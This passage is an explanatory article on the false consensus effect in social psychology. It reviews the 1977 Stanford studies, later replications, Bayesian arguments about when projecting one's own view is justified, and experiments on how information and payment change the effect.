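# The false consensus effect and the projection of human values onto unknown minds

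## What is the false consensus effect, and how was it shown?

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view or make a choice to think it is more common than other people think it is. For instance, students who would wear a silly sign around campus give a higher estimate of how many fellow students would wear it than students who would refuse do. Social psychologists named the effect in 1977 and have since reported it for political opinions, personality traits, tastes in bread and many other things. It is one form of social projection, the broader habit of expecting others to resemble oneself, whether or not the expectation is justified.

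In most of the research, people estimate the views of others much like them, often students judging other students, and a survey can in principle show whose estimates were accurate. People also form expectations about minds whose views nobody has surveyed, such as a god, an animal, an extraterrestrial or an AI system. How far the student findings apply to such minds depends on what the experiments measured, and the usual one-line summary of them is slightly inaccurate.

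### A gap between two guesses

That summary describes the effect as an overestimate. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, a chapter for students, define it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House, who named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), made a narrower claim. In their definition, people consider a choice between two options and each give a consensus estimate, which is a guess at the percentage of some group who would pick the first option. The false consensus effect occurs when people who would pick that option themselves (endorsers) give a higher average estimate than people who would not (non-endorsers), whatever the true percentage is.

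Ross and colleagues predict only that a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers will find the act less odd than other people do. He can still know that hardly anyone would join him. The researchers also said that abusive and non-abusive parents might both underestimate how common child abuse is, and the effect would still hold as long as the abusive parents gave the higher estimate. Brian Mullen and colleagues took the same view in a 1985 review of the research, writing that the hypothesis has "no direct bearing" on whether people overestimate, underestimate or correctly estimate support for their own position. Some economists later quoted that sentence in a *Correction to Footnote 9/10*.

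Researchers had observed the false consensus effect before it had a name. Ross and colleagues cite Katz and Allport, whose *Students' Attitudes* (1931) reported that the more a student admitted to cheating, the more of his fellow students he thought had cheated. Over the following decades, researchers found similar correlations for political beliefs and personal attributes. In their 1977 paper, Ross and colleagues proposed a general hypothesis to explain these results and tested it on four groups of Stanford undergraduates.

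### The four Stanford studies

Study 1 gave 320 students one of four short stories, with 80 students reading each. In the supermarket story, a man in a business suit asks whether you like shopping at your local store, and you honestly say yes. He then reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so the chain can use the film in a television commercial. In the term paper story, your class votes on whether to write papers individually or in teams of three who share a grade. In the traffic story, you were speeding, but you find that the summons is full of errors, and you can either pay a $20 fine by post or contest the charge in court. The last story is about a referendum on reviving the space program.

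The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option. Only afterwards did they say what they would do themselves.

| Story and option | Students who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket: sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Term paper: individual papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
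| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Space program: vote for the cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |

All four gaps are in the predicted direction, and each is statistically significant. Averaged over the stories, people who endorsed the first option estimated its popularity at 65.7%, compared with 48.5% among those who didn't.

The share of students who actually chose each option shows why the relative definition matters. Students who preferred individual papers guessed that 67.4% of their peers would side with them, and 80% of the sample did. They underestimated their own support by a good margin. They still count as evidence for the effect, because the 16 students who wanted group papers put the figure lower still. The students who would contest the traffic ticket also sold themselves short: they expected 48.3% to do the same, and 54% did. (Eighty students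 are a rough stand-in for "your peers", so one shouldn't lean hard on the exact size of these errors.)

Study 2 tested the limits of the effect. Another 80 students categorized themselves using 35 either/or descriptions and estimated how many "college students in general" fell into each category. Events made an item about President Nixon's removal from office obsolete, which left 34. On 32 of these, as predicted, students who placed themselves in a category gave higher estimates for it than students who did not. The other two items, preferring basketball to football and attending a religious service once a month, each showed a one-point difference in the opposite direction.

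The size of the effect varied widely between items. Supporters of the women's liberation movement thought 57.3% of students supported it, while other students estimated 33.4%. Students who often thought about dying estimated that 44.0% of students did so, while those who did not estimated 25.6%. But students who placed themselves left of centre politically and students who did not gave almost the same estimate of how many were left of centre, 59.7% and 58.0%. Only 17 of the 34 items showed a significant difference even at a lenient threshold (p < .10), and none of the five items on everyday activities, such as watching television or playing tennis, did. The same 80 people answered every item, so the 34 results are not independent. Items on expectations about politics and the future gave some of the clearest results. One of them asked whether humanity would discover extraterrestrial life by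 the year 2000, and students who expected this thought the expectation was more common than other students did.

These results all come from questionnaires, and people may not do what they say they would do. Studies 3 and 4 addressed this concern with a request odd enough that some people would agree and others would refuse. The request was to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or, in another version, "Repent", and to tally the passers-by who commented. In Study 3, 104 students only read about the request. Those who said they would wear the board estimated that 61.4% of their peers would agree to, while those who said they would refuse estimated 30.4%.

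In Study 4 the request was real. Eighty students came for what they thought was research on communication techniques, and the experimenter showed them the board and asked them to put it on. They could refuse and keep their course credit. Each student marked a choice in private, with 48 agreeing and 32 refusing, and then estimated what others would do. Students who had agreed thought 62.2% would agree, while students who had refused thought 33.0% would. Both groups therefore expected a clear majority to choose as they had, so at least one group was wrong.

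The gap was about 40 points for the "Repent" sign but about 17 for "Eat at Joe's", a difference the combined figure hides, and one of the groups had only 12 students. The experimenters also couldn't assign students to agree or refuse. Ross and colleagues concede that some students may have decided partly by asking themselves what most people would do, in which case their guesses about others shaped their choices as well as the reverse. Study 4 does show that the effect isn't limited to hypothetical choices.

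### Reading character into the other choice

The same experiments tested a second, less discussed prediction, that people infer more about a person's character from choices unlike their own. For example, if someone drinks liqueur at breakfast, neighbours who don't would infer more about that person's character than neighbours who do.

To measure this, Ross and colleagues had the students in Study 1 rate the typical person who would take each option on four traits, which for the supermarket story were shyness, cooperativeness, trust and adventurousness. The scale ran from −50 to +50, and zero meant that the rater saw no reason to think the person differed from average. The researchers combined the distances from zero, so a high score meant a strong inference about character in either direction.

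Students who chose the first option in a story gave an average score of 54.9 to the typical person who shared their choice and 75.4 to the typical person who did not. For students who chose the second option, the averages were 65.1 and 79.8, respectively. The difference was less consistent across stories than the one for consensus estimates. It was clearly significant for the supermarket and term paper stories, marginal for the traffic ticket story and weak for the space program story.

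In Study 4, the students judged the character of two people who were supposedly earlier participants, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused. They saw a short list of each person's likes and dislikes. The experimenter had invented both lists and swapped them between the wearer and the refuser so that the lists could not produce the result. Students who had refused the sign drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer (139.7, now summed over eight traits) than about the fellow refuser (106.8). Students who had agreed to wear it scored the two almost alike, at 120.1 for the wearer and 125.3 for the refuser. The finding is again the difference between the two groups, since the refusers found wearing the sign strange, while the wearers found neither choice especially strange.

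The two findings are linked because someone who does what hardly anyone else would do must be unusual. Ross and colleagues tested whether this explains the whole pattern by statistically controlling for the consensus estimates. In the supermarket and term paper stories, the rater's own choice still had some influence on the trait ratings. In the other two stories and both sandwich board studies, that influence disappeared. Most of the difference in character judgements therefore seems to be associated with the consensus estimates.

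The psychologists Jones and Nisbett had argued in 1972 that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by personality, because actors and onlookers see different things. Ross and colleagues cautiously suggested that misjudged consensus could produce much of the same pattern on its own. Everyone has acquaintances who respond differently from them in many situations. People who think those responses are rarer than they are will see many marked traits in their acquaintances and few in themselves.

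### How large the effect is, and whether it lasts

In their 1985 meta-analysis, Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the hypothesis from 23 studies. The average correlation between people's own position and their estimate of other people's positions was 0.31, which psychologists usually call moderate. According to Zubrod and colleagues, the effect was larger when researchers asked about fewer choices and when people gave their estimate before stating their own choice. Study 1 at Stanford had both features, since each student read one story and gave the estimate first. Study 2 asked every student about 35 items and found a less consistent effect. The large gaps in Study 1 are probably near the upper end of the effect's range.

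The false consensus effect has held up unusually well in replications, while many well-known results in social psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them. Replications matter because an average over published studies can mislead if journals mostly print successes. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published effects, most of them in dozens of separate samples. Two of the 28 were the supermarket and traffic ticket stories. The results below are in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large.

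| Story | People in the replication | Estimate by endorsers | Estimate by non-endorsers | *d* in 1977 | *d* in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket: sign the release | 7,205 | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 7,827 | 72.5% | 48.8% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The supermarket effect was significant in every sample, and the traffic ticket effect in 93% of them. Both effects were larger than in the original studies, whereas three-quarters of the project's 28 effects were smaller, and 13 of the 28 disappeared or reversed.

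Still, Klein and colleagues repeated only two imaginary dilemmas, not the sandwich-board experiment. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other repeat of the 1977 paper, *The "False Consensus Effect"*. The older meta-analysis covers a wider variety of questions, so its correlation of 0.31 (a *d* of roughly 0.65) is probably the better guide to how strong the effect is in general.

Mullen also studied the effect in recordings of *Play the Percentages*, a game show whose contestants estimated how many people in the studio audience could answer a trivia question. According to Brett Pelham, a social psychologist writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, contestants who knew an answer consistently overestimated how many of the audience knew it. A better guess could have won them thousands of dollars in cash and prizes, so their error cannot be explained by the carelessness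 people might show on an unimportant questionnaire.

### Why minorities overestimate most

Pelham adds that the effect is much stronger among people who hold a minority view. In his example, 30% of a sample of college students believed that alien life with technology exists somewhere in the universe, and those students guessed that about 60% of their peers agreed.

Part of the reason is that a smaller group has more room to overestimate its support. A group that makes up 30% of the population can overestimate by as much as 70 points, while a group that makes up 70% can do so by at most 30. Pelham's extreme example is the shape of the earth, where flat-earthers can overestimate their support by almost 100 points and the 99.9% who think the earth is round can do so by at most 0.1 points.

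The believers' overestimate does not by itself show a false consensus effect. Suppose that all the students, believers and disbelievers alike, had no idea and guessed 50%. The believers would overestimate their support by 20 points, and the disbelievers, who are 70% of the sample, would underestimate theirs by 20. There would be no false consensus effect, because both groups gave the same estimate. A minority can be expected to overestimate its support whenever people are unsure and guess near the middle of the scale. Pelham's figures therefore show a large overestimate, but they show the false consensus effect only if the disbelievers put the share of believers below 60%. That is likely, but Pelham does not report what the disbelievers guessed.

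In the term paper story, the fifth of the students who wanted group papers thought 54.1% would want them, an overestimate of 34 points. The other four-fifths underestimated support for their own choice by 13 points. A reader who saw only one group's answers could wrongly conclude that people generally overestimate their support, or that they generally underestimate it. The 21.5-point gap between the two groups' estimates of how many students would want group papers is the one measure that describes both groups. Such a gap may not be a mistake, because a person's own choice is some evidence about what others will choose.

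### Pluralistic ignorance and false uniqueness

Two other terms describe errors about what other people think, and both sound like the reverse of false consensus. Floyd Allport introduced the first, pluralistic ignorance, in the 1920s. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, defines it as group members systematically misestimating their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* explains that, typically, people in the majority wrongly think they are in the minority. For example, most Americans in one study wanted their country to act with others in foreign policy, but many of them believed that most Americans wanted it to act alone.

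*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) provides a recent example on a larger scale, comparing real with perceived opinion in 11 countries. In every country, people overestimated the number of sceptics and underestimated how many of their compatriots think humans are partly, rather than mainly, the cause of climate change. The underestimates ranged from 2.8 percentage points in India to 29.1 in China. Estimates of how many people think humans are the main cause erred in both directions, with Brazilians guessing 12.3 points too low and Chinese respondents 17.3 points too high.

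False uniqueness is the belief that one's own view is less common than it really is. Some researchers use the term more strictly, for cases where people who hold a view give lower estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it. In that strict sense, it is the opposite of the false consensus effect, so the two cannot occur together on the same question.

The false consensus effect can occur alongside pluralistic ignorance and, in the looser sense of the term, false uniqueness. Imagine a town where 70% of people support a new tax, but supporters think 45% of the town supports it and opponents think 30% does. This is pluralistic ignorance because the majority believes it is a minority. It is also false uniqueness, because supporters underestimate how common their view is. Yet their estimate is still 15 points higher than the opponents', a false consensus effect of ordinary size.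 So evidence that a population badly misjudges its own views doesn't show whether its members project their views onto others.

### Choices, traits, opinions and values

The evidence for projection is strongest for choices in a described situation. Three of the four Stanford studies concern what people would do or did do, and so do both of the large replications. The evidence for traits includes the items in Study 2 on shyness, optimism and bad temper, and later work such as Krueger and Clement's *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994), in which people estimated how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory. The television contestants were judging what other people know, which is neither a choice nor a trait.

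Research on opinions has grown most in recent years. Among the studies that Zubrod and colleagues summarise, Furnas and LaPira (2024) found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites estimated public opinion as closer to their own views than it was. Steiner and colleagues (2025) found that people who overestimate how many others share their political preferences are more likely to hold populist attitudes and distrust political elites. Bunker and Varnum (2021) found stronger false consensus effects among heavier users of social media, though the difference was smaller than laypeople expected.

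There is much less evidence about values. No question in the 1977 studies was about what people want for its own sake or what they think matters most. The closest topic was support for the women's liberation movement. Among later studies, Bunker and Varnum included social motives, and Weinschenk and colleagues (2021) asked about democratic norms such as the peaceful transfer of power. People who were more committed to those norms tended to think that commitment was more widely shared, particularly if they were conservative. These motives and norms can reasonably be called values, but the participants were judging their own society.

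A choice is a poor measure of a person's values. One student might refuse to wear the "Repent" sign because she dreads being laughed at, and another because he is devout and thinks it mocks his religion. Both may guess correctly that many others would refuse. Each may also assume that the others share their reason, but their estimates of the percentage who would refuse would not reveal that assumption.

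## When is it a mistake to judge others by oneself?

The students who agreed to wear the sandwich board and those who refused gave different estimates of what their peers would do. They could not both be right, and Ross and colleagues treated such gaps as evidence of bias. As Krueger and Clement reconstruct the reasoning, one's own answer is a single case, so anyone who has other information about a group should ignore it. If everyone did, endorsers and non-endorsers would give the same average estimate, so a gap would mean that somebody had reasoned badly.

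The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that judging others by oneself is not necessarily a mistake. A person's own response is weak evidence of how others would respond, but it is still evidence, so two people who respond differently should reach different estimates. At least one of them will be wrong, even if both reasoned correctly.

### A sample of one

Krueger and Clement explain Dawes's argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. Every number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior; a prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence. Before you draw a chip, your best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%.

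You then draw one chip, and it is blue. An urn with no blue chips is now impossible, and mostly blue urns are now more likely than mostly red ones because they yield a blue chip more often. For instance, the probability that the urn holds exactly 80 blue chips rises from 0.99% to 1.58%. Averaging all 101 possible urns, weighted by their new probabilities, gives an estimate of 67% blue. Someone who drew a red chip would estimate 33% blue by the same steps.

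Dawes treats a person's own choice like that first chip. A student who has no idea how many of her peers would wear the sign should estimate two-thirds if she would wear it herself and one-third if she would not. The two estimates differ by 33 points, and each is a correct inference from the evidence the student has.

Few people know as little about their peers as this, so the argument needs a more general form. Suppose a student's first guess, before she considers her own answer, is *m*, and that her knowledge of her peers is worth *n* observations, meaning that it influences her estimate as much as the answers of *n* people would. Her own answer then counts as one more observation:

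- an endorser should estimate (*nm* + 1)/(*n* + 1)
- a non-endorser should estimate *nm*/(*n* + 1)
- the justified gap between them is 1/(*n* + 1)

The gap between the two students' estimates depends only on *n*, how much they already knew, and not on their first guess *m*. A uniform prior means that *m* is one half and *n* is 2, as if each student had already met one person who would wear the sign and one who would not. If both students also learn the answers of *k* other people chosen at random, those answers affect both estimates equally, and the justified gap shrinks to 1/(*n* + *k* + 1).

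The table applies these formulas to four levels of prior knowledge. The second column shows how far the true percentage would typically lie from a first guess of 50%.

| Prior knowledge, in observations (*n*) | Typical error of the first guess | Justified gap | Justified gap after 20 other people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (uniform prior) | 29 points | 33.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 4.8 | 21 points | 17.2 points | 3.9 points |
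| 10 | 15 points | 9.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

### Does this excuse the Stanford students?

In the four stories of the 1977 study, the average estimates were 65.7% and 48.5%. This gap of 17.2 points is about half of what a uniform prior would justify, so by that standard the students relied on their own choices too little. Setting 1/(*n* + 1) equal to 0.172 gives an *n* of about 4.8. The students therefore reasoned soundly if what they knew about their peers was as informative as the answers of about five people.

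A uniform prior is hard to defend for Stanford undergraduates judging other Stanford undergraduates. It treats 2%, 50% and 98% as equally likely shares of students who would sign the supermarket's release. The students lived and studied with their peers and could probably rule out the extremes, so their *n* should have been above 2, perhaps far above it. But they could know their peers well without knowing how those peers would answer this odd question, since most had presumably never watched anyone decide whether to appear in a supermarket commercial.

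An *n* of 4.8 describes someone whose first guess is typically off by about 21 points. That is believable, since students in Krueger and Clement's study missed by 22 points on average when they estimated, without help, how many people would agree with various personality statements. But people may have useful knowledge and fail to use it, in which case a low *n* describes their performance rather than their knowledge.

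The fit is weak support for Dawes, because almost any gap matches some value of *n*. The space program story, with a gap of 8.9 points, gives an *n* of about 10. In Study 2, the question about being left of centre gives about 58 and the one about supporting women's liberation about 3. It seems unlikely that students knew 18 times as much about how many of their peers were left of centre as about how many supported women's liberation, though they may well have known more about their peers' politics than about their willingness to wear a sign. The gap of about 40 points for the real "Repent" sign gives an *n* of 1.5, which is less knowledge than a uniform prior represents, so even complete ignorance would not fully justify it. That figure is rough, because only 40 students faced the request.

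Whether people give their own answers too much weight therefore depends on what they knew beforehand, which the 1977 study did not measure. Later researchers addressed this problem by comparing estimates with the true figures, or by giving people information about others and observing how their estimates changed.

### When projecting improves a guess

Projection can make estimates more accurate because most people are in the majority on most questions. In Krueger and Clement's example, 70% of film-goers like each of two actors, and 70% dislike each of two others. If tastes in the four actors are unrelated, 65% of film-goers side with the majority on at least three of them, and only 8% do so on one or none. A film-goer who doesn't know which of her tastes are unusual does best to assume that each is common, though she may be wrong about some.

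In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) tested how much people gain from judging others by themselves. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. Hoch then worked out how heavily each participant should have weighted their own position, given what else they seemed to know about the target.

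The participants in Hoch's study projected a good deal, yet 65% would have been more accurate if they had projected more. The result depended heavily on the target. Among people predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting a spouse. Some participants overestimated how far others agreed with them but would still have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Hoch's explanation is that they had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently. One's own attitude is at least consistent, and can easily be a better guide than an unreliable stereotype.

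These results are evidence against the idea that projection is generally harmful. They don't rule out a narrower criticism, that people project by habit and fail to adjust when they have better evidence or are judging a mind less like their own.

### Warnings and feedback

Krueger and Clement tested that charge. In their first experiment, 122 Brown University undergraduates agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry" and "I have no fear of spiders", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each one. The questionnaire's manual supplied the true figures for American adults.

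Because each student gave 40 answers, the researchers could calculate two correlations per person. The first, between a student's own answers and her estimates, measures projection. The second is between her answers and her errors, where an error is her estimate minus the true figure. If she projects only as much as the facts support, her errors should be unrelated to her answers. If she overestimates the popularity of the statements she agrees with, relative to those she rejects, the second correlation is positive. Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect.

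The average correlation was 0.35 for projection and 0.16 for the truly false part. Both are modest, but neither is likely to be chance. In more familiar units, they mean roughly that students rated the statements they agreed with 14 points more popular than the ones they rejected, while the real difference was about 6 points. (This conversion assumes that students agreed with about half the statements.)

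Before making their estimates, some students received a warning to bear in mind that people who agree with a statement usually guess too high and people who disagree usually guess too low. A second group saw the true percentage after every estimate, a third had both kinds of help, and a fourth had neither. None of the help reliably reduced projection or its truly false part. The average gap between endorsers' and non-endorsers' estimates was 12.7 points with no help and 9.1 points with both kinds, a difference that chance could explain. The correlation for the truly false part was, if anything, higher in the group with both kinds.

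Feedback reduced the students' average error from about 22 points to about 19, mainly because they stopped making such extreme guesses. They became better at estimating percentages in general but still favoured their own side.

Yet the students would have been less accurate without projecting. The correlation between their estimates of each statement's popularity and the true figures was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

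The students also couldn't tell how well their own answers predicted other people's. Some students matched the majority far more often than others and so had good reason to project more, but the correlation between how typical a student was and how much she projected was only 0.003. Unusual students therefore made the worst errors, because they projected as much as everyone else from less representative answers.

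Two features of the experiment probably made the students look worse at predicting others than they were. Krueger and Clement left out statements with which more than 80% or fewer than 20% of adults agree. A student who reasonably allowed for such extremes would project more than this selection justified, although students who saw the true figures could have noticed the narrower range. The students were also Brown undergraduates estimating the answers of American adults, so they were not a random sample of the population they were judging. Hoch had likewise found overprojection mainly when graduate students predicted the answers of the average consumer.

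### Other people's answers

Krueger and Clement's second experiment didn't require assuming anything about what participants already knew. If you know your own answer and the answer of one other person chosen at random from the same group, both should affect your estimate of the group's answers equally, whatever you knew before.

In the study, 97 students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people would agree. Those who agreed estimated 65.5% on average, and those who did not estimated 45.4%. Each student then saw one other person's answer, supposedly chosen at random from a database, and guessed what that person would estimate. The students expected the other person to project about as much as they had. Finally, they could revise their own estimates.

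In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points, more than twice the 9.5 points for the other person's answer. The 20-point gap in the first estimates corresponds to an *n* of about 4, so each answer should have made a difference of about 17 points. Together, the two answers moved the estimates by nearly the right amount, 31 points instead of 33. Students who agreed with the statement while the other person disagreed estimated 58.9%, and students in the reverse position estimated 47.2%, although both groups had seen one answer of each kind.

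A student might defend giving her own answer more weight than a stranger's by saying that she knows hers is sincere, while the stranger may have clicked without thinking. That could explain some difference in weight, but it is less convincing for the third experiment, where the evidence from other people was much stronger.

In that experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant by chance and hearing that he had agreed, and estimated again. They did the same for three participants and then for 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would have refused. After the 20 participants, the gap was still 14.9 points.

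With a uniform prior, the justified gap after hearing of 20 students is about 4 points, and starting from the *n* that fits the students' own first estimates gives the same figure. Even an *n* close to zero would not justify a gap above 4.8 points, so this result, unlike the 1977 averages, cannot be justified by assuming a convenient level of prior knowledge. The students narrowed the gap about as much as they should have after hearing from fewer than two people. They may have doubted that 20 people who all agreed could be a random sample, and nothing depended on their answers. But after hearing of 20 students in a row who agreed, refusers put agreement at only 51.8%, which is very low unless they dismissed most of that evidence.

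Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn. They too were cautious, estimating 83.6% blue after 20 blue chips when the correct figure was 95.5%. The first blue chip should have moved them from 50% to 67%, but three-quarters stayed at 50%. Students who ignore a single chip are unlikely to treat their own choice as a sample of one in Dawes's sense. Krueger and Clement conclude that people who project by the right amount probably do so for the wrong reason, which is that they assume without much thought that others resemble them.

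In *Beliefs about Others*, Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) found the same neglect of a single draw when they paid people for correct answers. A computer picked one of two urns, one with two dark balls and a light one, the other with two light balls and a dark one. One participant saw a ball drawn from the chosen urn and put back, then had to guess the colour of the ball a second participant drew from the same urn. If the two urns were equally likely and the first ball was dark, the chance that the second was also dark is 56%. About 70% of participants said it was 50%. Many explained that nothing had changed once the ball was back in the urn, overlooking that its colour was evidence about which urn the computer had picked.

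Demonstrations with real urns and extra practice draws helped little. The study found hardly any excessive projection, but it used randomly drawn balls rather than preferences or beliefs, so it does not show that people project their values too little. The result does make it less likely that people ordinarily project because they intuitively understand sampling.

### Paying for accuracy

The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel accepted Dawes's standard but reached a different conclusion. They call the consensus effect false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same population. *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2000) applied this test with real choices and payment for accurate estimates.

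Sixteen people in each session made a series of choices between two options, such as taking their payment immediately or receiving 10% more a month later. In half the rounds, they saw what four randomly selected participants had chosen before they estimated the choices of the other eleven. In all five sessions, participants treated their own choice as evidence but gave it too little weight, less than they gave each of the choices they saw.

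Engelmann and Strobel suspected that they had made the information too easy to use, since it was on the screen just when people needed it. In a second experiment, reported in *The False Consensus Effect: Deconstruction and Reconstruction of an Anomaly* (2004), they made it slightly harder to find.

The experimenters divided 128 students at the University of Bonn into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each student then chose whether to start a lottery. For each lottery, every member of the group had to pay 2 euros, the experimenters added another 2, and one randomly chosen member won the 10-euro pot. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had started a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right.

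Some students first learned how many lotteries their group had started. All four members of such a group had the same information about the group's choices, because each of them also knew their own. If they gave every choice equal weight, members who had started a lottery and members who had not should on average have given the same estimate. (This assumes that the two kinds of student did not already differ in what they knew about other people's taste for lotteries.)

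Others saw only their own winnings, but they could easily work out the number of lotteries from the last digit. A total of 8 or 18 euros meant one lottery, 6, 16 or 26 meant two, and so on.

Only groups that included both students who had started a lottery and students who had not could show a difference. In seven of the nine such groups where students had seen the number of lotteries, those who had started one gave the lower average estimate, the reverse of a false consensus effect. Only one of the nine clearly showed the effect. Where students had seen only their winnings, all ten mixed groups showed it. Although the numbers are small, the difference between the two conditions is too large to be due to chance.

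The average gap in those ten groups was 3.7 people out of 12, or 31 points, which is close to the 33 points that a uniform prior justifies for someone who knows nothing about anyone else. This suggests that the students made a sensible guess from their own choice without noticing that they had better evidence, rather than trying and failing to decode their winnings. They spent less time on their estimates than the students who saw the number outright, 59 seconds against 77, and of the 11 who said they had used their group's choices, 10 had worked out the number correctly.

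A third set of students guessed what the other members of their group had chosen before learning the answer. Their guesses showed the usual projection. Of the 23 who had started a lottery, 21 expected at least two of the other three to have started one, while six of the nine who had not started one expected at most one of the others to have done so. Committing to a guess did not stop them from adjusting once they saw the true number, as everyone who had guessed too high lowered their estimates for the other groups and everyone who had guessed too low raised theirs.

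Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the underlying problem is that people fail to use information that isn't prominent, and that the self has no special role in this. People rely on their own choice because it is the one piece of evidence they cannot miss.

Avoiding the false consensus effect did not make the Bonn students better at prediction. Ten of the 48 who saw only their winnings gave exactly the right number, compared with six of the 48 who saw their group's choices. Those who saw only their winnings also missed by slightly less on average, 2.7 people against 3.1. The better-informed students apparently relied too heavily on the three choices they saw, as if such a small sample had to resemble everyone else.

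### What the dispute leaves standing

Money alone does not remove the false consensus effect. It persisted among the Bonn students who saw only their winnings, though they could have earned 15 euros by being right, and among contestants on *Play the Percentages*, who had far more to gain. Plainly stating what others chose is not always enough either, since Krueger and Clement's students were told this and mostly disregarded it. The effect vanished when Engelmann and Strobel offered both money and a plain statement of others' choices.

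These experiments don't prove that people need both clear information and payment to avoid the bias. Engelmann and Strobel paid everyone in their 2004 experiment, so it cannot show what clear information would have done without payment. The tasks also differed. Engelmann and Strobel's students in Bonn judged people in the same room who had just made a real decision about money, while Krueger and Clement's students read about a stranger in a database or imagined meeting one. According to Krueger and Clement, earlier studies that told people about others' behaviour also had mixed results. In one of them, by Goethals (1986), the bias disappeared when the sample matched the real figures.

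Krueger and Clement overstate their case by calling the bias "ineradicable" in their paper's title. Their evidence that people can hold on to their own view against plain information still stands, as does the finding that a warning does not help. Engelmann and Strobel's explanation fits the Bonn results well, but it does not easily explain why most of the original gap remained among students who saw 20 unanimous answers on the page. Both accounts may be right about different situations. People may discount other people's answers when these are hypothetical and use them, even too much, when they are real and conspicuous.

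Both sides accept that a gap between endorsers and non-endorsers is not in itself an error. It is an error when people give their own answer more weight than a comparable person's, or when the gap stays wide as evidence about others accumulates. The original Stanford results do not settle whether the students made either error. The students had no survey of their peers to consult, and a 17-point gap is about right for someone with a vague idea of what other students are like.

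Dawes's calculation also depends on the judge belonging to the group being judged and having an answer as likely to be typical as any other member's. It applies well to a student judging fellow students and less well to a student judging all American adults. When the target is from outside the judge's population, the formula can't be used to determine whether any gap is justified, or how large it should be.

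## Why do people use themselves as the model for other minds?

A person's own answer is some evidence of how others in the same population would answer, but Krueger and Clement's urn experiment suggests that few people project for that reason. If something other than statistical reasoning makes people project, they may also project onto minds from a different population.

Ross and colleagues suggested four possible explanations in 1977. Our friends resemble us, our own choice comes to mind easily, we imagine the missing details when a situation is vague, and we want to feel normal. Later researchers added two accounts of the reasoning itself. In one, people start from their own view and correct it too little. In the other, they use their own decision-making as a working model of someone else's. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

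### Friends who resemble us

People choose friends partly because they agree with each other, so the people they know best are a biased sample of the public. A smoker with many smoking friends may overestimate the national smoking rate, and a non-smoker with few may underestimate it, even if neither gives any special weight to their own habit.

Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, built a simple model of this process. They assume that people estimate the national figure from their social circle, meaning the adults they meet face to face, and that they recall only a fraction α of the acquaintances who fit the question. If *s* is the percentage of a person's circle who smoke, the model gives three answers:

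- asked how many people smoke, the person says α*s*
- asked how many do not smoke, the person says α(100 − *s*), which implies that 100 − α(100 − *s*) do
- asked for both figures, which must add up to 100, the person says *s*, because the forgetting cancels out

Suppose smokers make up 60% of a typical smoker's social circle and 40% of a typical non-smoker's, and everyone recalls 80% of the relevant people. The size of the false consensus effect then depends on who answers which question.

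| Smokers estimate how many people | Non-smokers estimate how many people | Smoking rate implied by smokers | Smoking rate implied by non-smokers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | smoke | 48% | 32% | 16 |
| do and do not smoke | do and do not smoke | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| smoke | do not smoke | 48% | 52% | −4 |
| do not smoke | smoke | 68% | 32% | 36 |

The effect reverses in the third row, although nobody's friends or memory have changed. Most studies use one of the first two arrangements, which give similar results. Galesic and colleagues think this has made the effect look more robust than it is.

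In a test of the model, 104 people recruited online answered questions about ten characteristics, including smoking, belief in God and having lacked money for food in the past year. The gaps changed with the wording much as the model predicts. On the food question, the gap reversed when people who had lacked money estimated how many others had. The gaps in national estimates also had a correlation of 0.89 with the gaps in what people reported about their own circles.

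The test has two weaknesses. Only about 19 participants had lacked money for food, so each version of that question went to about six of them. Also, nobody checked participants' reports about their social circles, which they gave in the same sitting and format as their national estimates. Someone who projects onto the nation may project onto acquaintances too, and the two sets of answers would then agree even if the circles were perfectly representative.

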